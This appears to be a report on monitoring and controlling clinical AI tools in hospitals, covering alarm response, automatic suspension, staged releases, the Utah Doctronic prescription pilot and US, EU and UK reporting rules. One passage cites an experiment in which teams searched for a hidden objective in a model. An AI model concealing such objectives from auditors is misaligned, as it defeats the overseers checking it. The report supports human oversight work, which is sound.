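An alarm protects patients only if a person or software can act on it. In the earlier example of a tool that handles 400 cases a day, leaving the tool in use during a 14-day investigation would cause more extra errors than occurred in the 8 days before the alarm.

Many hospitals may not be ready to respond quickly. Joyce and colleagues write that there are no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI, and that tools often lack a clearly accountable owner. A hospital can reduce its need for quick responses by changing its tools more slowly, so that staff finish checking one version before the next arrives.

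### From alarm to restart

Suppose a laboratory renames a blood test at 2 pm, and the monitor for a sepsis score raises an alarm at 3 pm. The response might go like this:

1. **Triage:** The person on call checks whether the fault is real. They look for missing data, recent releases and changes in other systems, and confirm that the monitor itself is working.
2. **Suspension:** Someone with the authority to do so hides the score.
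3. **Fallback care:** Nurses screen patients for sepsis by hand.
4. **Correction:** If a release had caused the fault, staff would return to the previous version. Here they repair the link to the laboratory instead.
5. **Tracing:** Staff use the logs to find every patient who received a wrong score after 2 pm, and clinicians reassess them.
6. **Restart:** Staff test the repair, and a named person switches the score back on.

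Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to decide before launch who reviews the monitoring results, who manages version updates and who makes the final decision on safety. Hospitals should also reassign these duties when people change jobs. At Duke Health in North Carolina, each AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who investigate safety reports together with a specialist reviewer.

Neither owner can be available at all hours, so the power to suspend a tool should probably go to a role that somebody always fills, such as the nurse manager on duty. Many people could safely have this power if fallback care works well. Fewer people should be able to switch the tool back on, because that requires evidence that the fault is gone.

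Returning to the previous version helps only if a release caused the fault. In Scotland, the mammogram reader Mia hadn't changed, so no earlier version would have solved the problem. To undo a faulty release, the hospital needs the old version along with its threshold and settings, and the company behind a foundation model may have withdrawn that version. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn that when hospitals retrain their own copies of a model, the growing number of versions makes it harder to trace which one is in use where.

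Joyce and colleagues also recommend planning a substitute workflow before launch. This is easy for a score that adds a warning to normal care, but harder for a tool that has replaced somebody's work. If an agent renewed 480 prescriptions a day and a doctor needed two minutes for each, switching it off would add 16 hours of work a day. A clinic that no longer had the doctors to do that work would be reluctant to suspend the agent, even after a convincing alarm.

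To trace affected patients, staff have to estimate when the fault began. The last time a CUSUM chart's total stood at zero is a reasonable estimate, but it can be slightly late. In the earlier sepsis example, the total last stood at zero after the first patient, when the fault had already begun. Staff should therefore look back somewhat further.

### Yellow, orange and red alarms

Most alarms don't justify switching a tool off. Al-Horani and Tadesse's framework has three tiers that match the response to the severity of the problem. The examples and deadlines below are invented, because the framework doesn't set time limits.

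| Tier | Response | Example | Possible deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Investigate | The alert rate rises from 10% to 12% | 3 working days |
| Orange | Recalibrate | Patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a true risk of 20% | 1 week |
| Red | Return to an earlier version | A new release leaves allergies out of notes | 1 hour |

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without rebuilding the model. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) mention procedures that use the data to choose the most suitable update, from simple recalibration to full retraining.

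One weakness of the tiers is that they tie each remedy to the severity of the fault, when the right remedy depends on the fault's cause. A renamed blood test could make a sepsis score dangerously wrong and so deserve a red alarm, but restoring an earlier version of the model would not help, because that version would go wrong in the same way.

The other weakness is the order of the steps. After the software assigns a colour, staff assess the clinical impact and look for the root cause before deciding whether to continue, recalibrate or return to an earlier version. That order makes sense for a yellow alarm, but for a red one it would be safer to suspend the tool before looking for the cause.

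### When software should suspend a tool by itself

Automatic suspension is the fastest response, but it sometimes switches off a tool that is working properly. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, f the harm per hour that the fault would cause, and b the harm per hour of doing without the tool. Suspension is the better choice if:

p × f > b

Suppose the earlier agent, which renews 60 prescriptions an hour, has a fault that makes it write three of them with the wrong dose. If one wrong dose in 20 injures a patient, the faulty agent causes 0.15 injuries an hour (f). While the agent is off, 60 renewals an hour are late. If one late renewal in 1,000 injures a patient, suspending the agent causes 0.06 injuries an hour (b). The hospital should then suspend the agent automatically if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.06 ÷ 0.15, or 40%.

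That chance depends on how common faults are. If the monitor raises one false alarm a year and catches one real fault every three years, only one alarm in four is real. At 25%, the hospital should leave the agent running while somebody investigates. Good fallback care makes it safer to act on an uncertain alarm. If doctors could step in to handle the urgent renewals, preventing nine in ten of the injuries from delay, the break-even point would fall to 4% and automatic suspension would be clearly justified.

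Some tools should stay on even when the alarm is certainly real. Suppose a sepsis score normally catches 16 of 20 cases a week, and a fault reduces this to 14. The score would catch none if it were switched off. The hospital should warn staff and repair the score while it keeps running, unless nurses rely on it so heavily that they no longer look for sepsis themselves.

A hospital can also restrict a tool instead of stopping it. It might require a doctor's approval for each of the agent's orders, or switch off a mammogram reader only for X-ray units with new software.

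Automatic suspension matters most at night and at weekends. If the person who can suspend the tool works from 8 am to 6 pm on weekdays, they are absent for 70% of the week, and an alarm at a random time would go unanswered for about 14 hours on average. An alarm at 6 pm on a Friday would go unanswered for 62 hours. If the agent worked around the clock, it would write 186 wrong prescriptions in that time and injure about nine patients. An on-call person who responded within half an hour would limit the number of wrong prescriptions to one or two.

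A hospital that can't afford such cover could let the software suspend the agent outside office hours, or run the agent only when someone is on duty. It can also avoid installing updates just before a weekend. OpenAI finished releasing its faulty GPT-4o update on a Friday and didn't begin restoring the old version until Monday.

### Silent running and staged release

The other remedy is to let a tool change no faster than people can check it. If a new version needs 50 days of testing and the vendor releases one every two weeks, the hospital will never finish checking one before the next arrives. It can stay on one version and skip some releases if the vendor allows this and announces its changes. Joyce and colleagues say hospitals should require vendors to highlight any version change that may affect safety.

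Before switching to a new version, the hospital can run it in shadow mode, where it processes real cases but clinicians don't see its output. In the London mammogram trial, the Google tool was running in shadow mode when it flagged too many women, so the team could reset its threshold without affecting anyone's care.

Shadow mode can also make checking much quicker. Suppose a new version gives a different yes-or-no answer from the old one in 3% of 400 daily cases. Clinicians need to review only those 12 cases a day, because in the rest both versions are right or both are wrong. If, after ten days, the new version was wrong in 80 of the 120 reviewed cases and the old one in 40, the new version would have made 40 more errors in 4,000 cases, so its error rate would be one percentage point higher. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such an uneven split.

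Silent running can't show how clinicians would respond to the tool, such as whether they would trust its mistakes or ignore its warnings. It also reveals less about agents. If an agent's order for a test never goes out, nobody learns what the agent would have done with the result.

Releasing the new version to a few wards first can reveal these problems while exposing fewer patients. Suppose the new version increases the error rate from 5% to 7%, labels take 30 days to arrive and correction takes 7 days. The table compares a hospital-wide release with a release to two wards that handle 40 cases a day. The monitor raises about one false alarm a year in both scenarios.

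| | Whole hospital | Two wards |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect enough cases | 3.5 days | 20 days |
| Extra errors in that time | 28 | 16 |
| Extra errors during the wait for labels | 240 | 24 |
| Extra errors during correction | 56 | 6 |
| Total extra errors | 324 | 46 |

The staged release prevents 278 errors, almost all of them during delays that last equally long however many patients are involved, such as waiting for labels, correcting the fault or waiting for Monday morning. It prevents few errors while the monitor collects cases, because the monitor needs hundreds of cases regardless and a small release mostly takes longer to supply them. Staging therefore helps most when labels or responses are slow.

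The first wards also have to resemble the rest of the hospital. Two surgical wards wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only pregnant women.

Hospitals can also introduce upstream changes in stages, such as upgrades to X-ray units. If the Scottish screening programme had been using Mia for patient care and tracking the recall rate for each X-ray unit, it could have seen the rate jump after the first upgrade and postponed the others.

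### Retesting after a change

A hospital can test a tool whenever something changes instead of waiting for the next scheduled audit. Joyce and colleagues say that a change to a tool, or to the plan for managing its risks, may call for a new review. Changes to laboratory codes, scanner software and drug lists could also prompt a review, but only if the AI team hears about them. An inventory of AI tools could list the systems that feed each one, so a laboratory planning to rename a test would know whom to warn.

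Retesting tools after each important change can catch faults sooner than quarterly audits, with less work. Suppose a hospital has 70 tools that each undergo two important changes a year. Quarterly audits would require 280 reviews a year and, if they never missed a fault, would find one after 45 days on average. Retesting after each change would require 140 reviews, and staff could do many of them on the day of the change.

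But nobody can schedule a test for a change they don't know about. Drift has no starting date, and a supplier may alter a foundation model without notice. Hospitals would still need continuous monitoring and an occasional full audit to catch these changes.

### Change control plans

In the United States, predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) similarly let makers of medical devices release agreed updates without a new submission to the FDA. According to Al-Horani and Tadesse, the maker defines in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will validate the results. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 also asks for an assessment of the benefits and risks of the planned changes.

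A plan approved in advance can shorten the time it takes to correct a tool. For example, the maker of an AI tool that reads mammograms might get permission to set a new threshold whenever X-ray software changes, as long as it first tests the threshold on enough images. After an upgrade like the one in Scotland, the maker could fix the problem without waiting for a new authorisation.

However, the plan covers the maker's changes to its own device. It can't stop a hospital from upgrading an X-ray unit, and it doesn't guarantee that the maker will hear about the upgrade. It can allow retraining in response to drift, but only within limits the maker set before the drift occurred.

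The FDA's authorisation also doesn't prove that an update will work at a particular hospital, because the right threshold can vary as widely between health systems as it did for the Epic sepsis model.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a scheme in which an AI system gains independence as it handles more patients. The system, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients verify their identity, photograph their medication and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and changes in their health. The system can't start new treatments or renew controlled substances.

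State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

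1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, and patients can ask for one at any point. Doctronic reports to the state monthly, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

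The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the system therefore recommended about two renewals that neither doctor accepted and made about nine referrals that doctors thought unnecessary.

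The 97% figure is lenient because a renewal counted as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a problem it never asked about. The state has begun an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, says doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

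After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The pilot has moved slowly. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal.

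Despite those terms, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in April for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. The American College of Physicians objects to any later phase without a doctor's review at the time of renewal, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

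Linking the system's independence to the number of patients is better than linking it to the calendar, since the system then doesn't gain independence during a month with few patients just because time has passed. But 250 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare dangers. If one prescription renewal in 500 were dangerous and each patient made one request, doctors would have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous renewal in phase one. The pilot also began with 191 drugs, an average of about 1.3 patients per drug.

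Phase two would provide much more evidence, but patients could receive their drugs before a doctor reviewed the decision, and the agreement sets no deadline for these reviews. At the rates from the first five months, about 720 of the 1,000 patients would get a renewal, including about 22 whose renewal neither doctor accepted.

In phase three, small samples could easily miss a fault. Suppose the system handled 3,000 renewals a month, and an update made it overlook a drug interaction in ten of them. A 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every patient interaction, which may catch some of these errors but could miss the same errors as the system.

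The biggest gap is that the agreement doesn't restart its patient count when the software changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. A system that was allowed to operate independently because it was cautious could therefore become less cautious while subject only to monthly spot checks. Counting patients separately for each important version would close this gap.

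Utah has since approved other pilots with somewhat different rules. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla Health's system, which prescribes creams and gels for acne. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 weekly, then checks at least 10% each month. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. That lets the state examine the results first, whereas a patient count alone doesn't measure how well the system has performed.

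### The cost of going slowly

Slower releases also delay improvements. Many organisations were still running version 1 of the Epic sepsis model about three years after Epic released the more accurate version 2. Some may have had good reasons to wait, but their patients probably received less accurate predictions.

The benefit of caution depends on how often releases are harmful and how quickly staff can check them. Suppose a tool handles 400 cases a day and a good release would cut its error rate from 5% to 4%, preventing four errors a day. Limiting that release to two wards for 50 days would allow about 180 errors that a full release would have prevented. The same limit prevents 278 errors when the release is bad, so it reduces errors overall only if about 40% or more of releases are bad.

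A ten-day silent run would forgo only 40 gains and, if it always caught the bad release, prevent all 324 errors. It would therefore do more good than harm if at least 11% of releases were bad. These figures treat all errors as equally serious, so a hospital should accept longer delays for a tool whose mistakes could kill.

The objection is stronger when the new release repairs a known fault, because patients may be in danger while staff test it. But a hurried repair can introduce another fault. If the hospital can return to a version it has already checked, patients are protected while staff test the repair properly. When no safe version exists, staff can run a short set of fixed test cases, release the repair to the patients most at risk from the old fault and monitor them closely.

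## Who has to monitor, and what the rules require

Medical device laws set deadlines for reporting harm, but they rarely say how soon anyone has to find a fault. The reporting period usually starts when a hospital or manufacturer learns of an injury, so a fault that nobody notices can last for years without anyone missing a deadline. Faults are also hard to detect early because the necessary information is split between several organisations.

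### What each organisation can see

The company that sells a clinical AI tool knows when it releases a new version and what changed. The hospital knows when it upgrades a scanner or renames a blood test, and it eventually learns what happened to the patients. If the tool is built on a foundation model, a third company knows when that model changes, but it may not know that hospitals use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an earlier finding that foundation model developers learn how people use their models only if the companies that deploy them collect and share this information.

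The split delays detection because the vendor could pool cases from many hospitals but lacks the labels, while each hospital has labels for only its own cases. A small hospital with 40 cases a day needs about 20 days' worth of labelled cases to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7%. If a release caused that rise at 20 such hospitals and they all sent their labels to the vendor, the vendor would need only about two days' worth, but without the labels it may not notice the rise.

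Finding the cause also takes longer. A hospital can check its own systems, but it has to ask the vendor about recent releases, and the vendor may have to ask the model supplier. If each took a week to answer, the wait would add two weeks to the exposure window unless the hospital suspended the tool in the meantime.

Outsiders without the right access may not find the cause. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The experiment wasn't clinical, but a hospital that buys a commercial tool usually can't see the training data either.

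Privacy law can stop organisations from sharing activity logs, because these may contain personal data. Vendors may also have promised their business customers confidentiality. But a CUSUM chart requires only a record of whether each output was right or wrong, so a hospital could avoid most of the privacy problem by sending the vendor just a daily count of cases and errors for each software version.

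### Reporting deadlines in the United States

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives these deadlines for medical devices, including those that use AI:

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 working days |
| Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
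| Maker | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |

Each deadline runs from the day the hospital or maker becomes aware of the event. The rule sets no limit on how long it may take them to become aware, or requirement for how often anyone must check a device.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals to file a report if a device "has or may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury, so they don't need proof that the device caused the harm. But somebody still has to suspect the device. If a broken data feed suppresses a sepsis alert and the patient dies, the staff may never connect the death to the software.

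Hospitals also don't have to report malfunctions, though they can report them to the FDA voluntarily. A hospital that found and repaired a broken data feed before anyone was seriously injured could legally tell nobody, even if other hospitals had the same fault.

When a hospital does report a serious injury, the FDA might not hear of it until 44 days after the hospital did. The hospital has 10 working days, or about two weeks, to tell the maker, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. The tool in the earlier example, which makes eight extra errors a day, would make about 350 more in that time if nobody acted. A responsible maker would act sooner, and the five-day rule for urgent cases would cut the delay to about three weeks. The reports go to the maker and the FDA, not directly to the other hospitals that use the tool.

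The reports may not reveal much about AI faults. In a December letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (2025) complained that the reporting system has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI. It suggested adding details such as whether a device's patients differ from those in its training data. These details would make reports easier to analyse, but they wouldn't help anyone notice the faults that go unreported.

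These deadlines do not apply to AI tools outside the FDA's authority. Besides documentation software, such tools may include those for care coordination and contacting patients, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A note-writing tool that leaves out a patient's allergies could therefore cause serious harm without triggering a report under these rules.

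### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA asked how makers and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including what timeframe they consider, how they balance expert review with automated monitoring, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. The agency was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. It noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The request was for discussion only, so it set no monitoring frequency or time limit for finding a fault.

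Commenters disagreed about who should do the monitoring in more than 100 submitted comments, according to MedTech Dive. Device makers mostly opposed new requirements. Their trade group, AdvaMed, argued that duplicate or overly prescriptive rules could harm safety and innovation, and that no single approach would suit every device.

Device makers already have duties under the FDA's quality rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed several, including monitoring feedback, handling complaints and dealing with products that don't meet their specifications. These measures work well when a customer notices a problem, but less well for a small rise in errors. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, pointed out that makers also collect device logs, though logs alone don't show what happened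 to the patient.

The manufacturers' association also argued that locked models may carry less risk and might not need monitoring after launch. The jump in Mia's recall rate after the Scottish X-ray upgrade is strong evidence against this, because Mia itself hadn't changed.

Hospitals wanted monitoring but said vendors should be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association argued that hospitals often can't see how a tool works, which makes its flaws harder to find. It asked for standards specifying what vendors measure, what results should prompt further evaluation and what vendors must tell users. Monitoring would range from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on risk. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, not clinicians, to do the monitoring.

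But the association wanted to exempt administrative software and many tools that support clinicians' decisions. It argued that hospitals sometimes build such tools to use for only about six months, so extra requirements could make them impractical. That concern is reasonable for a short-lived tool but weaker for a risk score that hundreds of hospitals use for years, because under the exemption no one, including the vendor, would have to meet the new standards for it.

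Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, told the FDA that people experience a device's mistakes as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Traditional reports rarely capture these burdens. For example, if a screening tool recalled twice as many healthy women, most would suffer worry and inconvenience but no serious injury, so the reporting deadlines would not apply to their cases. Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, asked for disclosure when AI influences a patient's care and when a model is updated.

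### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which creates new content such as text or images. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Comments are due by 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 have been submitted, with widely varying advice.

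Hall Render lists three possible kinds of monitoring from the paper:

- repeating the benchmark tests that the device took before it went on the market
- having independent clinicians review a sample of its work
- watching for drift or falling performance

The first two would complement each other, because clinicians who review real cases can find upstream faults that fixed benchmarks miss.

How quickly these checks would detect a problem depends on how often they are run, which the paper leaves open. Quarterly benchmarks would be as slow as quarterly audits. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for nightly comparisons, which could shorten the delay to about a day. In 2024 the firm asked the FDA whether nightly tests would be enough to catch a cloud provider that changed a model without notice. Innolitics helps companies build AI devices and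 get them authorised, so it has a commercial interest in how the FDA answers.

The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of the monitoring, but accepts that they would need evaluation too. Stanford's EMM failed to flag many missed brain bleeds, which supports that caution.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards, which may be the most consequential idea in the paper. Innolitics favours this because a study before launch covers one version of the model and one group of patients, and can cost more than a young company can afford. Monitoring can also find failures that nobody could have predicted.

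The trade makes sense only if monitoring can find a fault before it does much harm. The trade could work for a tool that drafts notes, if clinicians check a sample the next day and the hospital can switch the tool off. It would be much harder to justify for a cancer screening tool, given its long label delay. In both cases, the first patients would bear the extra risk.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the ideas for monitoring after launch may require new legal powers. Under the current quality rules, a change to a device's design triggers new checks after release, so a device that drifts without one could escape them.

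### Changes to foundation models and agents

A device maker is responsible for the finished product even if another company can change the model inside it, so the maker could be accountable for a change that it didn't make and may not know about. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the maker would have to evaluate the whole device because evidence about the foundation model alone isn't enough.

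The discussion paper includes a question about how makers should detect such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. For example, a contract could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice and keep the old version available so the maker could test the new one before switching. A large device company might negotiate this, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

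The FDA's possible responses to a change range from having the maker document it internally to requiring authorisation before it takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Prior authorisation would provide an independent check instead of leaving the maker to judge its own work, but it is slower and could delay an urgent repair. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could avoid that delay for changes the maker foresaw, though a maker whose device is built on another company's model may not be able to foresee many of them.

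The FDA also proposes letting suppliers voluntarily give it confidential information about their models in a master file. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing the supplier's secrets. The file could cover the model's training data, known failures, performance in different patient groups, and any commitment to announce updates. It wouldn't authorise the model for medical use.

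A master file could help the FDA assess a device before launch, but it would speed up detection only if the supplier also warned device makers about each update. Suppliers may not want to take part. Innolitics quotes the paper's concern that they have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

For agents, the main question is how much freedom and potential for harm should lead to closer oversight. The paper places each function on a grid. One axis runs from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other shows how serious an error could be. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even if both act alone. It would be sensible to require much faster detection for the second agent, but Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much monitoring each part of the grid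 would require.

Possible benchmarks for agents include recognising when other software returns an error and waiting for human approval before taking an irreversible action. The FDA hasn't proposed separate rules for agents, and agents that only handle administrative work may not count as medical devices.

Formal rules could take a long time. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue final guidance on change control plans until December 2024. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. Meanwhile, the agency can set precedents through individual decisions, as it did when it approved the first change control plans in 2020.

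### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union's monitoring duties are more explicit, but they also set no time limit for finding a fault. Article 72 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The effort must be proportionate to the risk, but the article doesn't specify how often the provider must check the system. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.

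The Act also gives hospitals duties because they have information the provider lacks. Hospitals that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to trace most faults in a sepsis score, but too short for a screening tool whose missed cancers take three years to show up. Other laws may require hospitals to keep the logs longer.

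Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for certain widespread or critical incidents. As adopted, it exempts medical devices from most of this reporting because device law already covers them. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, makers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

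The same regulation does require makers to update their safety reports at least once a year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for many medium-risk ones. The update summarises what the maker's surveillance has found, so it doesn't ensure that anyone measures the device between updates. A fault that came to light only through a yearly update would go undetected for six months on average.

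The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, oversees AI medical devices mainly through general device law. In Great Britain, regulations that took effect in June 2025 require makers to run a surveillance system and give them the same 15, 10 and 2 days to report serious incidents. These deadlines are much shorter than the 30 days US rules allow for most reports, but they also start only when the maker learns of the incident, so the shorter deadlines make little difference if a fault goes unnoticed for six months.

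### Hospital guidance and missing methods

In voluntary guidance from 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI ask hospitals to monitor AI tools after deployment, pay more attention to riskier ones, and share reports of safety problems confidentially. The guidance doesn't set a monitoring frequency or a time limit for detecting problems. It could still influence hospitals that want to be ready in case the recommendations become accreditation requirements.

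Rules may be vague partly because experts haven't agreed on how to monitor AI. For the NIST report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They found that monitoring methods and tools lack trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, and some didn't know what to do after a monitor detected something unusual. They also struggled to keep up with vendors' frequent releases. The report lists who should monitor, and how often, among the open questions.

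The report collects expert opinion on AI in general, especially generative systems, and doesn't test any methods. Its conclusions are too pessimistic for some clinical tools, because the mathematics of detecting a rise in a known error rate is well established, although nobody has agreed on how to score a misleading clinical note.

A regulator could therefore ask for more precision without imposing one frequency on every tool. It could require each vendor to state the smallest fault its monitoring is designed to catch, how long detection would take at a given hospital and how often false alarms would occur. A vendor might state that, at a hospital with 40 cases a day, it would detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7% within 20 days plus the label delay. The hospital could then judge whether that was fast enough. For text generators, the vendor could make a narrower statement about specific errors,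 such as omitted allergies.

### Who should pay

Vendors are best placed to do work that is the same for every customer, such as rerunning fixed tests and checking new versions. If 200 hospitals each spent a month of staff time setting up the same tests, they would use almost 17 years on work the vendor could do once. The vendor would probably raise its prices to recover the cost. The American Hospital Association says makers have often done this with the application fees they pay to the FDA.

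Spreading the cost of monitoring across a vendor's customers would help small hospitals. Suppose monitoring a tool costs a hospital $50,000 a year in staff time, however many patients it serves. That comes to about 34 cents per case at a hospital with 400 cases a day, and almost $7 at one with 20. If the vendor did most of the monitoring and charged every customer by the case, the small hospital would pay far less.

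But a vendor has reason to set lenient limits, since an alarm could damage its reputation or lead to a recall. It also can't see every local change, such as the X-ray upgrade in Scotland. So even if vendors paid for all the monitoring, hospitals would have to tell them about upstream changes, and someone independent should check the limits.

Shared registries could pool results from hospitals that are too small to detect a fault on their own. The Coalition for Health AI's plan to collect local performance results is a step toward this. A registry would be more independent than a vendor, but it needs funding and prompt data. Quarterly submissions would cause the same delays as a quarterly audit, while daily counts of cases and errors could reveal a shared fault much sooner.

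Monitoring rules are hardest to set for rural hospitals. The American Hospital Association says that many rural and other safety-net hospitals haven't adopted AI tools because they lack the staff and resources to oversee them. Strictly requiring every hospital to monitor its AI tools could keep useful ones from patients at these hospitals, but exempting the hospitals would leave those patients less protected. The association wants federal agencies to offer training, technical help and possibly grants.

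Money for software alone wouldn't be enough, because someone has to respond to its alarms. A group of rural hospitals could share an on-call specialist to investigate them, as long as a nurse or doctor at each site has the authority to switch the tool off.
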